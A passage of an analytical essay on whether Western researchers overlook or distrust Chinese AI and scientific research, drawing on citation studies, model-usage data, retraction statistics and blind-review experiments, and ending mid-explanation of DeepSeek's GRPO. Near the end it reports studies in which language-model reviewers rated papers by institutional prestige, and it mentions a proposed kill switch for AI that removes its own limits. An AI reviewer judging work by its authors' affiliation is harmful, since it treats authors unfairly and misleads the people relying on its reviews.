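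Prejudice against Chinese people doesn't explain these results well, because it would presumably also affect chemists with Chinese names in other countries, such as Singapore. Qiu and colleagues think American chemists are mostly less aware of work from China because they don't share the same professional networks. If so, they are overlooking the papers rather than distrusting them. However, Qiu's team couldn't rule out hostility to Chinese institutions, because their sample included no foreign scientists working in China. Language seems to matter little, since all the articles were in English-language journals and those from English-speaking countries got no extra American citations.

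One weakness is that only about 14% of the American articles that cited the matched papers were on PubMed's lists of similar work. Qiu and colleagues restricted the study to these lists so as to leave out citations that authors add to please an editor or mention a famous name. The 28% therefore applies to closely related research, not to every American citation.

Applying the figure to AI is also risky. Chemists usually work in medium-sized laboratories under one senior scientist, and Qiu and colleagues caution against extending their results to fields with different team structures or patterns of migration. In AI, researchers post their papers openly before publication and can test a new method within days if the code is available, so good work may be easier to notice. Some American AI laboratories are also made up largely or entirely of Chinese students, according to Zhao and colleagues,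 and in chemistry such authors cited Chinese work most evenly. Both differences suggest a smaller discount in AI.

On the other hand, far more AI papers appear each year than anyone can read, so personal networks matter more for deciding what to look at. Free access alone may not help much. Fry and MacGarvie (2024), cited by Qiu and colleagues, found that Chinese preprints on COVID-19 got less attention than comparable American ones. They found no sign that networks explained the difference, so the awareness explanation may not hold even in other parts of the natural sciences.

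The discount in chemistry showed no clear decline for articles published between 2000 and 2018. A longer Chinese track record in science probably won't be enough to make Western researchers cite Chinese work in proportion to its quality.

### Does China mostly cite itself?

China's large share of citations in the AI Index shows little about Western readers if most of those citations came from other Chinese researchers. Researchers in every country cite domestic work more than chance or relevance would predict, but this home bias is difficult to measure.

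Deng, Ma and Liu (2026), in *China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact*, used some 45 million publications from Web of Science, a large index of journals, covering all sciences from 1980 to 2025. They calculated two rates for each paper:

*home reference rate = references to papers from the same country ÷ all references with a known country*

*home citation rate = citations from papers in the same country ÷ all citations with a known country*

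If a paper from Wuhan lists 40 references and 16 of them are Chinese, its home reference rate is 0.4. If 50 later papers cite it and 30 of those are Chinese, its home citation rate is 0.6. The home reference rate depends only on what Chinese authors choose to cite, but the home citation rate also goes up when foreign researchers ignore the paper.

The home citation rate for Chinese papers has consistently been above 50%, the highest of the five countries that Deng and colleagues compared. But a country that publishes more will get more domestic citations even if researchers ignore where papers come from. To estimate how many such citations to expect, they built a null model, which randomly shuffled which paper cited which while preserving the years and each paper's number of references and citations. For example, a 2020 paper from Shanghai that cited a 2015 paper from Ohio might swap that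 reference with a 2020 paper from Paris that cited a 2015 paper from Seoul. They repeated the shuffle ten times and used the results as the expected rates.

They then divided the observed rate by the expected one. A ratio of 1 means no home bias, and a ratio of 1.5 means 50% more domestic citation than expected by chance. China's ratio for references has fallen steadily over the past decade and a half, while those of the United States, India, Britain and Germany have stayed stable. China's ratio for citations has also fallen and is relatively low among the five countries, though both of its ratios are still above 1.

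Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2025), in *Paper tiger?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They examined about 200 million citations to articles in 461 top journals and found that China had by far the largest home bias of any major country, and that this bias was growing. They measured it by subtracting a country's share of the world's publications from the share of its citations that come from home, rather than by using a ratio. The last two columns below are calculations from their figures.

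| Country | Citations from home | Home bias as a difference | Expected share | Home bias as a ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 57.2% | 42.3 points | 14.9% | 3.8 |
| United States | 37.1% | 15.9 points | 21.2% | 1.8 |
| India | 26.8% | 23.2 points | 3.6% | 7.4 |
| Iran | 24.8% | 23.2 points | 1.6% | 15.5 |

China has by far the largest home bias when it is measured as the difference between the actual and expected shares of home citations, but ranks below India and Iran when it is measured as the ratio of the two. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. If a country's expected share grows from 5% to 25% while its actual share grows from 30% to 60%, the difference rises from 25 to 35 percentage points but the ratio falls from 6 to 2.4.

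Country size skews both measures. A ratio can't go above 20 when the expected share is 5%, or above 4 when it is 25%, because the actual share can't exceed 100%. Some of the fall in China's ratio could therefore be a mathematical effect of its growth. A difference can understate a small country's strong preference for its own work, because the country may have few domestic papers to cite.

This doesn't fully settle the disagreement, because China's ratio in the table is still twice America's. The benchmarks also differ. Qiu and colleagues calculate China's expected share over the whole period from 2000 to 2021, but most citations to Chinese papers come from the later years, when China published much more, so 14.9% is probably too low. Deng and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping publication years fixed in the shuffle, but they acknowledge that they don't control for research field. A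 materials scientist in China may cite Chinese papers because China leads in materials science. Qiu and colleagues did compare fields separately, and China still had the strongest home bias in 18 of 20.

Deng and Ma work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and a state research project for China's five-year plan helped fund their study. Their conclusion suits the Chinese government, which is a reason to check the method but not to dismiss the result. Qiu works at a Chinese university, and China's national science foundation helped fund Qiu's less flattering study.

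### Less home bias, but still too few foreign citations

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations*, looked at foreigners' behaviour more directly. They analysed 39.35 million journal articles from 2000 to 2022 and modelled how often researchers in one city cite those in another. The expected number of citations was:

*α × f(t) × nᵢ × nⱼ × θⱼ × C ÷ dᵝ*

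In this formula, *nᵢ* and *nⱼ* are the numbers of publications from the citing and cited cities, and *d* is the distance between them. *θⱼ* is how much the cited city's work attracts citations in general, whether through quality or reputation, and *f(t)* adjusts for the age of the cited work. The constants *α* and *β* set the overall level and the effect of distance. *C* is the preference of one country for citing another that remains after accounting for these factors, relative to how it treats countries on average.

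Other countries' preference for citing China rose over the period but stayed negative, while their preference for citing the United States was strong throughout. American authors showed almost no tendency to cite Chinese work, while Chinese authors were far more inclined to cite American work. Distance had very little effect on citations between countries.

These estimates depend partly on the model's assumptions. If researchers everywhere outside China cite Beijing less than expected, the cause could be Beijing's general appeal (*θ*) or a preference against China (*C*), and no data can completely separate the two. Wu and colleagues also accept that a negative preference might have causes other than unfair treatment, such as national funding arrangements.

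Wu and colleagues' result is consistent with Deng and colleagues' finding that China's home bias is falling. Suppose chance predicts that 40% of citations to Chinese papers come from China, and the real figure is 55%, a ratio of about 1.4. Foreigners then supply 45% of the citations instead of the expected 60%. If the expected Chinese share later rises to 50% and the real one to 58%, the ratio drops to about 1.2, but foreigners still supply 42% instead of 50%. As long as China's citation ratio is above 1, its papers get a smaller share of their citations from abroad than the null model predicts. The shortfall that Wu and colleagues describe is already present in Deng and colleagues' data, and both groups found that it was shrinking.

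According to the abstract of *Building a Wall Around Science*, a paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, scientists in China have cited American research less as political tensions have risen, while American citations of Chinese research have stayed the same on average. The decline doesn't necessarily increase China's home bias, because scientists there may cite more German or Korean research instead.

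For AI, the main weakness of these large studies is that they leave out conference papers. Deng and colleagues included only articles and reviews, and Wu and colleagues only journal articles, so they miss most papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, studied AI specifically and found that China and the United States exchanged fewer citations than a null model predicted, with the gap growing between 2000 and 2021. But they combined citations in both directions, so this doesn't show whether Americans were neglecting Chinese work or the other way round.

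### Chinese models in research papers

Researchers can rely on Chinese work without reading a Chinese paper, for example by downloading a model. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of arXiv preprints for five families of open-weight models: Qwen and DeepSeek from China, Llama and Gemma from the United States, and Mistral from France. American and Chinese researchers mentioned the Chinese models at broadly similar rates. Authors at companies showed only a modest preference for models from their own country.

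This is a much more even picture than the citation studies give, but mentions in abstracts are an imperfect measure of use. An American team that tests DeepSeek for security flaws will probably name the model in the title, while a team that uses Qwen to sort medical records may mention it only in the methods section, where Jin and colleagues didn't look.

Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched the full text of 21 million articles and trained software to distinguish models that the authors had used from those they had only mentioned. The main comparison covers 48,129 papers from January 2023 to June 2026 that each used a single family of models, since these authors had presumably chosen one tool for the job. Authors at Chinese institutions had 2.23 times the odds of choosing an open-weight model, after allowing for the date and research area. (Odds are the chance of choosing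 such a model divided by the chance of not choosing one.)

Nearly all of this difference came from Chinese models. The table shows the estimated share of papers that used a Chinese open-weight model, adjusted for research area. Dunivin classified papers by their first and last authors only.

| Authors' link to China | 2023 | 2026 (to June) |
|---|---|---|
| Institution in China | 2.2% | 37.1% |
| Chinese name, but no known institution in China | 0.6% | 15.4% |
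| No known link | 0.3% | 9.2% |

In 2026, researchers without a link to China chose Chinese open-weight models about a quarter as often as those at Chinese institutions. Even so, their use of these models had grown roughly thirtyfold in three years. They chose non-Chinese open-weight models in 18.5% of papers, compared with 15.0% for researchers at Chinese institutions, so Chinese researchers don't seem to favor open-weight models in general.

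The group with no link to China also includes researchers in countries such as India and Japan, so it is not quite the same as the West. In the 2026 data, Dunivin could identify a country for the first or last author in just 39.5% of the papers that used only Qwen. Records were more often incomplete for authors with Chinese names, particularly those who had used open-weight models, so the real gap may be somewhat wider than the table shows.

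Jin and colleagues' even result and Dunivin's uneven one are compatible if Western researchers often study Chinese models but less often choose one as their only tool. Dunivin's figures fit this explanation. Papers that use several model families usually compare them, and in 2026 Qwen appeared in 62.1% of these papers, almost as many as OpenAI's GPT models (64.6%). In papers that used a single family, Qwen's share was 22.0%, half of GPT's. However, Dunivin didn't break down the comparison papers by country, so some of Qwen's popularity in them must come from Chinese authors.

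Western researchers may prefer American models because they already have a ChatGPT subscription or code that works with it, rather than because they distrust Chinese models. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China, so researchers there have a strong reason to use Qwen or DeepSeek even if they would prefer something else. Dunivin couldn't separate the effects of access, price, language and performance.

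Jin and colleagues also compared how often developers copied the models' code on GitHub. Chinese and American developers copied it at similar rates just after a release, but the number of copies kept growing for longer in China. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the study assigned copies to a country by the time of day they were made. If the times were in UTC, as they are in GitHub's public records, the study would count copies made during much of the European working day as Chinese.

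### Patents

Jin and colleagues searched the full text of American patents and found frequent references to Llama, ChatGPT and Claude but almost none to Qwen or DeepSeek. Since researchers at American companies do write papers about Chinese models, Jin and colleagues suspect that the companies use these models commercially but avoid naming them in legal documents.

That is plausible, but they didn't observe any company doing it. Publication delays could explain some of the absence. An American patent application usually becomes public 18 months after filing, so applications filed in the months after DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 would only have started to appear in the middle of 2026. A search of patents published in 2027 should show whether the delay was the reason.

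Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Patents in the United States and China*, studied which earlier patents inventors cite, using American patents granted up to 2023 and Chinese ones from 2010 to 2023. They measured how strongly American patents draw on Chinese ones with this formula:

*relative citation propensity = (citations to Chinese patents ÷ Chinese patents available) ÷ (citations to American patents ÷ American patents available)*

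A value of 1 would mean that American inventors were as likely to cite a given Chinese patent as a given American one. Dividing by the number of available patents keeps China's enormous output from being mistaken for influence. Fang and colleagues used the same method for Chinese patents that cite American ones.

Citation between the United States and China has generally risen in both directions since about 2005. But American AI patents cite Chinese patents less intensively than other American patents do, while Chinese AI patents rely on American ones more than other Chinese patents do. The imbalance is greatest in algorithms and data-intensive fields and smaller in hardware.

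AI patents may differ from the rest because there was less Chinese AI technology to cite. Fang and colleagues divided by all available patents, not just those in AI, and AI made up only 3% of the patents China granted in 2014, compared with 15% in the United States. An American AI inventor would have found relatively few useful patents in the Chinese stock, even if they knew all of it. The language barrier is a less likely explanation. It could matter more here than at NeurIPS, since Chinese patents are in Chinese, but American inventors in every field face it, so it can't easily explain why AI is different.

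In chemistry, where Qiu and colleagues could match papers by quality, American patents cited Chinese papers 30% to 42% less than comparable papers from other foreign countries. There is no equivalent estimate for AI.

### Why popular models may not lead to more citations

The AI citation studies by Zhao and colleagues and Gallo and colleagues both stop in 2021, while the figures on the use of models start in 2023. Western researchers may have begun to cite Chinese AI papers much more since DeepSeek and Qwen became well known. Nobody seems to have measured this yet, so we can't conclude from the older studies that American researchers in 2026 use Chinese models but still ignore Chinese papers.

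A model is also easier to notice than a paper. A researcher in Toronto who wants an open-weight model can compare a few dozen on a public leaderboard, and Qwen will be near the top even if she has no contacts in China. Chinese conference papers have no such ranking, so she relies much more on colleagues' recommendations to find them. This fits the explanation Qiu and colleagues favour for chemistry and suggests that Western researchers overlook many Chinese AI papers rather than reject them.

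Total citations could rise without changing this. Everyone who uses Qwen in an experiment has a reason to cite its technical report, so a few such reports could attract thousands of Western citations while the typical paper from Nanjing or Wuhan gets none. Anyone repeating Zhao and colleagues' count on recent NeurIPS papers would therefore need to separate citations to models from citations to other research, and should include company laboratories and mixed teams this time.

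## Is it reasonable to trust research less because it comes from China?

Western researchers probably overlook more Chinese papers than they reject, but some do reject them. Zhao and colleagues describe an unnamed prominent professor in an applied area of machine learning who advised students on Twitter to avoid talks by Chinese authors, saying the talks would be hard to understand or of poor quality.

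A poorly delivered talk is no reason to ignore the research, because a student who can't follow the talk can read the paper. Low-quality research would be a better reason, if it were common enough.

### What open-mindedness requires

Whether the professor is closed-minded depends partly on what the word means, and philosophers disagree about that. *Open-Mindedness as Engagement* (Kwong, 2015) compares two accounts of open-mindedness. Wayne Riggs thinks it means accepting that any of your beliefs could be wrong and watching for the habits of thought that lead you astray. Jason Baehr thinks it means being willing, and within limits able, to step outside your usual standpoint and take a different one seriously on its merits. Kwong defines it more broadly, as being willing to engage with unfamiliar ideas because you want to learn something true.

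Being open-minded about Chinese research doesn't require believing it or even being neutral about it. Someone can be fairly sure that most Chinese papers on a subject are weak and still be open-minded, as long as she would notice if the next one were good. She can also read that paper carefully and still reject it.

Baehr allows an exception that might help the professor. As Kwong explains it, a person has no reason to expect that taking an opposing view seriously will bring her closer to the truth if she has solid grounds for her own belief, reliable judgement on the subject and a reason to doubt whoever disagrees. But "Chinese authors" are many sources with different records, including engineers at Alibaba, doctoral students in Wuhan and, if the professor was going by names, people who have spent their whole careers in California.

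Nobody can attend every talk at a large conference, so skipping most of them isn't closed-minded. But the students could have chosen by title and abstract, which reveal much more about a talk than the speaker's nationality does.

### Retractions and paper mills

The best-documented reason for caution is that journals retract many Chinese papers. Chemistry World's *More than half of all retracted papers are from China, analysis finds* covers a study of 46,000 retractions by ten publishers between 1997 and 2026. Chinese institutions appeared on more than 52% of the retracted papers but produced 16.5% of all research in that period. If the ten publishers are typical, journals were about five and a half times as likely to retract a paper from China as one from elsewhere.

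Retraction is rare. RetractBASE's *2025 Annual report*, from a Spanish database of retracted publications, puts the Chinese rate at 3.9 per 1,000 papers, below Saudi Arabia (4.8) and Pakistan (4.7), so retraction rates give slightly more reason to distrust papers from those two countries. China has 50.3% of the retractions in the database, compared with 11.4% for the United States and 10.4% for India, but these shares partly reflect how much each country publishes.

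Many of the retracted papers come from paper mills, businesses that write fake papers, invent data or arrange publication for a fee. In *Behind China's retractions, a paper-mill economy built on incentives*, Ivan Oransky, co-founder of the website Retraction Watch, told Sami that this was "literally organized crime". He blamed a system in which people's careers depend on how often they publish, where they publish and how often they are cited. In a Nature analysis quoted by the Brazilian magazine Pesquisa FAPESP, the fraud expert Elisabeth Bik pointed to doctors who had to publish papers to get jobs or promotions.

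Retractions are concentrated in certain hospitals. According to a summary of the Nature analysis on the technology site Slashdot, journals had retracted more than 5% of the 2014–2024 output of Jining First People's Hospital in Shandong. That is over twelve times the national rate in RetractBASE, so knowing a paper's institution can be much more informative than knowing its country.

Retraction counts also depend on how hard people look for fraud. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) reported in October that China was intensifying its crackdown on misconduct. A month later, *Serious Academic Fraud!* (2026), from the Chinese science news site ScienceNet, reprinted the national health commission's sixth list of paper-mill cases, which had twelve entries. One concerned a breast cancer paper that a doctor in Dalian had bought and published in 2017. Another doctor, in Tianjin, had faked data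 in two rat studies from 2021 and is barred from publicly funded research for ten years. Investigations like these can push up the retraction rate years after the fraud, even if researchers have since become more honest. But journals catch only some unsound papers, so the rate of bad research is higher than the retraction rate in every country.

Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay found that American chemists' 28% citation discount on Chinese work appears in subfields where retractions are rare as well as in those where they are common. If fear of fraud were the reason for the discount, it should appear only where retractions are common.

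These statistics are grouped by institution and give no reason to doubt a chemist with a Chinese name at an American university. In *Bimodal Bias against Chinese Scientists in the American Academy*, Cook (2026) studied American departments of sociology, economics, chemistry and physics. Chinese men needed more citations than other men to get equally prestigious jobs, while Chinese women needed fewer than other women. The reliability of research done in China doesn't explain this difference between men and women.

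### How much of this applies to AI

Biomedical retraction rates are a poor guide to DeepSeek's technical reports. The company's engineers aren't under the same pressure as hospital doctors who must publish to be promoted but have no time for research, which makes those doctors obvious customers for paper mills.

AI has bad journals too. *4,500+ Research Papers Were Retracted in 2025* (2026), a post on a personal blog, attributes 1,041 of the retractions, or 23%, to the Journal of Intelligent & Fuzzy Systems, which publishes AI research. Across all fields, China accounted for 40% of the year's retractions, India for 20% and the United States for 6.5%. The journal's total isn't limited to papers from China. The post is a weak source, but it is enough to show that mass retractions happen in AI as well as medicine.

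Few leading AI researchers rely on journals like that one. They read conference papers and preprints, which the study in Chemistry World left out because it covered only scholarly journals. A low number of retractions at NeurIPS would not be very reassuring, since flawed conference papers usually stay online without being retracted. We therefore can't be sure that Chinese AI papers are less reliable than American ones, or quantify any difference.

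Inflated benchmark scores are a more common worry in AI than invented data. A developer can train a model on the test questions, deliberately or by accident. It can also test many versions and report only the best, or compare its model with a badly configured rival. Chinese and American companies both want customers and investors, so both have a motive to inflate their scores. It is hard to say who does it more. But when a company releases a model's weights, as many Chinese companies do, anyone with enough computing power can test the model on questions written after the release, which the developer can't have trained it on.

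### What origin is worth after a check

As an invented example, suppose 80% of the papers from one country are sound, but 60% of those from another. Suppose also that sound papers pass a check, such as rerunning the code, 90% of the time, while unsound papers pass it 20% of the time.

Of 100 papers from the first country, 72 of the 80 sound ones pass, along with 4 of the 20 unsound ones. A paper that passes therefore has a 72 in 76 chance of being sound, or about 95%. From the second country, 54 sound papers and 8 unsound ones pass, so the chance is 54 in 62, or about 87%. In general:

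*odds that a paper is sound after a pass = odds before × (0.9 ÷ 0.2)*

Each pass multiplies the odds by 4.5, wherever the paper comes from. A failure multiplies them by 0.1 ÷ 0.8, or one eighth.

| What the reader knows | First country | Second country |
|---|---|---|
| Origin only | 80% | 60% |
| The paper passed one check | 95% | 87% |
| It passed two independent checks | 99% | 97% |
| It failed one check | 33% | 16% |

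The difference in credibility between papers from the two countries falls from 20 percentage points before any check to 2 after two passed checks. A paper from the less reliable country that passes one check is also far more credible than a paper from the more reliable country that fails one.

It can be reasonable to use a paper's origin to decide what to check first, if reliability really does differ by country. But origin should count for little once other people have run the code, tested the model weights or replicated the result. It also counts for less when the reader knows something more specific, such as the laboratory's track record.

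The result depends on how good the checks are. If unsound papers passed 60% of the time, as they might with a hurried peer reviewer, one pass would raise the probabilities only to 86% and 69%. A second check also helps much only if it is independent of the first. Two laboratories that run a model on the same leaked test questions will get the same inflated score, so the second result adds almost no evidence.

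Readers should also avoid counting a paper's origin twice. A paper at ICLR has already passed peer review, so readers should start from the reliability of Chinese ICLR papers rather than that of Chinese papers in general.

A reader can initially consider Chinese papers less likely to be reliable and still be open-minded in Baehr's sense. But students who follow the professor's rule and never listen to Chinese speakers can't find out whether the professor was right, and they will be late to notice if Chinese research improves.

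### Experiments that hide or change the authors' identity

Researchers have tested whether knowing where a paper comes from changes how people judge it. *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) describes the best-known experiment in computer science. The organisers of WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining, randomly split its reviewers into a single-blind group, who could see the authors' names and affiliations, and a double-blind group, who couldn't. Each of the 500 papers went to two reviewers from each group.

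Tomkins and colleagues used the blinded reviewers' scores to measure quality. For papers of equal quality, reviewers who saw names had 1.63 times the odds of recommending a paper if it had a famous author, 1.58 times if it came from a top university, and 2.10 times if it came from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook.

Country made no clear difference. The odds were 1.01 times as high for American papers as for others, and 1.15 times as high when the reviewer came from the same country as the paper. Neither result was statistically significant. The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect, since the plausible range for American papers ran from about 0.66 to 1.55. It also compared American papers with all others, rather than with Chinese papers specifically. *The role of author identities in peer review* notes that other researchers have raised concerns about the experiment's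 design and methods. As Tomkins and colleagues acknowledge, one difficulty is that reviewers bid for the papers they wanted to review, and those who saw names preferred papers from top institutions.

In medicine, Harris and colleagues found that the country research came from had a small effect on how clinicians rated it. In 2017 they asked 347 English clinicians to rate the same abstracts twice, once with a source in a high-income country and once with a source in a low-income one. *The role of geographic bias in knowledge diffusion*, a systematic review, gives the results on a scale from 0 to 100. When the research seemed to come from a high-income country, the clinicians rated its evidence 1.35 points stronger, a difference that could be chance, and its relevance about 4.5 points higher. Some of the gap in relevance may be sensible, because a treatment tested in a low-income country may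 not suit an English hospital.

In an earlier trial by the same group, 899 American public health academics rated four abstracts. They were more likely to recommend one of the four to a colleague when it had a rich-country source, but the results for the other three were inconclusive.

Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021) ran a much larger test, reported in *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*. They sent 4,147 scientists in six fields, including materials science and astronomy, an abstract from their own field. The abstract's author appeared to work at a famous American university, a less famous American university, or a less famous university in a country with lower scientific status. On a scale from 4 to 20, any average effect of country or institution was probably smaller than 0.3 points. Only two of 36 comparisons within fields were statistically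 significant, about what chance would produce, and one of those favoured the less famous university.

That is reassuring about people who read the abstract. But Nielsen and colleagues asked participants to read it, and they point out that scientists may dismiss work from less reputable places without reading the abstract, as the professor's students would have done. Only about 7% of the scientists they contacted completed the survey, and the most biased may have been the least interested in taking part.

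Older studies of real submissions also conflict. Nielsen and colleagues describe an analysis of 13,000 abstracts for American Heart Association meetings, in which American authors gained more than foreign ones when reviewers could see names. But Tomkins and colleagues summarise an experiment at the American Economic Review in which foreign authors did better when reviewers knew who they were.

### Reviewing at AI conferences

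The newest evidence on AI research comes from ICLR, which publishes the reviews of rejected papers as well as accepted ones. *Bias at the Borderline* (Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki, 2026) examined 10,416 submissions from 2019 to 2025 with scores close to the acceptance threshold, where a senior reviewer called an area chair has to decide. It compared papers from rich Western democracies with papers from everywhere else. China probably supplies most of the second group, though the paper doesn't report it separately.

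At equal scores, area chairs accepted papers from the second group 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points more often. ICLR hides authors' names from reviewers, but authors can post their papers online before the decision, so anyone can look up who wrote them. Papers from outside the West had an acceptance rate 2.6 points lower among those with such a preprint and 1.8 points higher among the rest.

We would expect that pattern if some area chairs marked down non-Western work when they knew its origin. But authors choose whether to post a preprint, and those who do may differ in other ways. Ibrahim and colleagues found a similar pattern for authors outside the top 25 computer science institutions, so prestige could explain some of the apparent effect of country. In 2026 the overall gap was 1.5 points against non-Western papers, which could easily be chance.

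The non-Western papers that area chairs accepted got slightly more citations than Western papers with equal scores. This could be because area chairs held non-Western papers to a higher standard, so the ones they accepted were better. But it could also be because Chinese researchers tend to cite Chinese work, and Ibrahim and colleagues did not conclude that there was discrimination.

AI models also review papers now, and prestige seems to affect their ratings. Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025), in *Justice in Judgment*, gave nine language models 252 ICLR submissions and changed only the author details. All nine favoured highly ranked universities, such as MIT, over lower-ranked ones, such as the University of Gondar in Ethiopia. For example, GPT-4o Mini gave accepted papers a better rating under the higher-ranked university in 15% of comparisons, a worse rating in 6%, and the same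 rating in the rest. One review by Google's Gemini listed an affiliation with the University of Lagos as a minor concern.

*Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2025) included Chinese names in a similar test of GPT-4o-mini, with every author at an American university. The results for Chinese, Indian and Asian American names varied so little that the paper combined them into one group, whereas affiliation with a prestigious university raised quality scores in every field. Both experiments used models that are now old. They suggest that an AI reviewer may be harder on a little-known university than on a famous one, but they don't show whether it would treat a Chinese university differently from an equally famous American one.

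### Believing Chinese claims too easily

People can also trust a Chinese claim too much, especially if it is surprising or useful to them. Suppose a laboratory in Hangzhou announces a model as good as the best American ones, trained with a tenth of the chips. An American company could cite it to ask for government support. Opponents of export controls could say that the controls had failed, and supporters could say that they needed tightening. All of them would have a reason to repeat the claim and little reason to check it. The mistranslated five-year plan, which made it seem that China was already building its enormous computing clusters, would be just as convenient for anyone arguing that America was falling behind.

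Surprising claims need more checking than ordinary ones, whichever country they come from. If a claim starts with a 10% chance of being true, passing the same invented check as before raises that chance to only 33%, so the claim is still more likely to be false than true. A second pass raises it to 69% and a third to 91%.

Some readers may go easy on Chinese work because they don't want to seem prejudiced, but judging a paper on its merits includes looking for its faults. Macharla Vasu and colleagues saw something like this leniency in a few of their AI reviews, where a model guessed that a paper from a little-known institution was the author's first and rated it slightly higher.

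Some claims in a technical report are easier to check than others. If a Chinese lab releases its model's weights, outsiders can find out within days how well the model performs. They can't confirm from the weights how many chips the lab used or what the training cost, and sanctions give Chinese companies a motive to be vague about hardware. A reader could reasonably accept the performance figures and still doubt the reported cost.

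## What has the West missed or misjudged?

Western observers have both overestimated and underestimated Chinese AI at different times, usually when they could have corrected the mistake by reading publicly available documents.

### The 2017 plan

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a national AI plan in Chinese. By early August, translators working with the American think tank New America had put a full English version online, so neither access nor language kept Western readers out for long. According to the plan, China should keep pace with the world's best by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

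Many Western readers treated these targets as forecasts. That November, Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, told a conference in Washington that China would catch up by 2020, be better than the United States by 2025 and dominate the AI industry by 2030. His dates matched the plan's, but he overstated its 2025 goal, which was for China to lead only in some areas.

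A target shows what a government wants, but an analyst still has to ask whether the country's companies can meet it. Ding tried to assess this in his 2018 Oxford report, *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, which gave China an overall score of 17 and the United States 33, based on chips, data, research and commercial activity.

In his 2019 TechNode article, Ding said that Westerners "consistently overinflate" Chinese capabilities, partly because few of them looked at what Chinese companies were doing technically. His evidence came from Chinese writers. The investment commentator Li Guofei interviewed Tencent insiders and found that the company's algorithms still gave a very imprecise picture of its users because departments treated their data as private property. WeChat's advertising algorithms, for example, belonged to a department that couldn't see the WeChat team's data. Li called the engineers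 working only on better algorithms "pitifully few". A writer for the Chinese site Huxiu argued that, of the four technology giants, only Baidu and Huawei were really doing AI.

Both pieces were public but in Chinese, and they reached English readers mainly through Ding. The China Project's *Hype and reality in Chinese artificial intelligence* reported his findings in April 2019 and predicted that this one would remain true for at least the rest of the year.

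Two essays about large companies are weak evidence for a claim about a whole country's AI. They also couldn't have covered DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund and didn't exist until 2023. But Ding's general conclusion was right about the most capable models. The best-known language model of 2020 was OpenAI's GPT-3. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, every model at the frontier from 2023 to late 2025 was American. Schmidt's forecast was more accurate about research output, since China now publishes more AI papers than any other country.

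### Warnings that few Western readers saw

Ding's article also mentioned two Chinese thinkers who had written about the risks of human-level AI. One was Zhihua Zhou, who leads a machine learning laboratory at Nanjing University. In a January 2018 essay in the China Computer Federation's magazine, Zhou defined strong AI as machines with human-level intelligence and a consciousness of their own. He wrote that mainstream research had never aimed at such machines and that progress in existing techniques wouldn't automatically produce them. He thought serious researchers should stay away from them even if they were possible, because they could threaten humanity's survival.

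Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, published a long essay the same year on the near-term and long-term dangers of AI. He worried more about a self-aware machine that could rewrite its own rules than about one that was cleverer than people. He also thought it unwise to give machines human desires and emotions, because people set a poor example. As one safeguard, he imagined a "Gödel bomb", a program that would destroy the system if the system tried to remove the limits people had placed on it.

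Ding brought up these essays because many Westerners assumed that Chinese people didn't care about AI ethics, especially privacy. Language was an obstacle, but machine translation in 2018 could convey the gist to anyone who had found the texts. Hardly any Western AI researcher would have thought to look in a Chinese computing magazine or philosophy journal.

The two essays don't show what most Chinese researchers thought. Zhou's argument also differs from the usual Western one, because he was worried about conscious machines, whereas many AI safety researchers think a system could be just as dangerous without consciousness. His description of the field is also out of date, since DeepSeek and other Chinese companies now say they want to build AGI. Still, Western readers who knew the essays would have been less surprised in May 2023, when Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Zhang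 Ya-Qin of Tsinghua signed an international statement on the risk of human extinction from AI.

### "The Illusion of China's AI Prowess"

In June 2023, Jeffrey Ding, Helen Toner and Jenny Xiao published "The Illusion of China's AI Prowess" in the American magazine Foreign Affairs. ChatGPT had been out for six months, and opponents of regulation were warning Congress that new rules would let China win. The three argued that China was well behind. They wrote that its developers mostly followed American and British work and relied on research and code that others had shared, that American export controls limited their supply of advanced chips, and that Beijing's censorship rules would hold them back further. They concluded that the United States could regulate AI without giving up its lead.

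They were right that China was behind and would remain so. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023, with a range of four to 14. They were also right about chips, as a shortage of computing power was still one of the main problems facing Chinese laboratories in November 2026.

The size of the gap changed much faster than a reader of the essay would have expected. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from SCSP, an American think tank concerned with technology and security, charts the gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks into one scale. Judging from its chart, the gap was about 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. Censorship didn't stop Chinese companies from releasing strong models, and China, supposedly a country of followers,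 produced a training method that American laboratories later copied.

The 2023 essay described the situation at the time accurately but gave too little weight to how quickly it could change. Neglect of Chinese sources hardly explains this, since Ding had been translating them for five years and had studied Chinese language models with Xiao. Using the essay now as evidence about China in 2026 would be a worse mistake.

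### DeepSeek's training method

DeepSeek posted *DeepSeekMath* on arXiv in February 2024. The paper described a new method for training language models, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It was free and in English, so neither access nor language caused the information gap in this case.

GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries something, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The trainer first has the model write several answers to the same question. A program or another model scores each answer, and the trainer compares it with the others:

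*advantage of an answer = (its score − the group's average score) ÷ the group's standard deviation*

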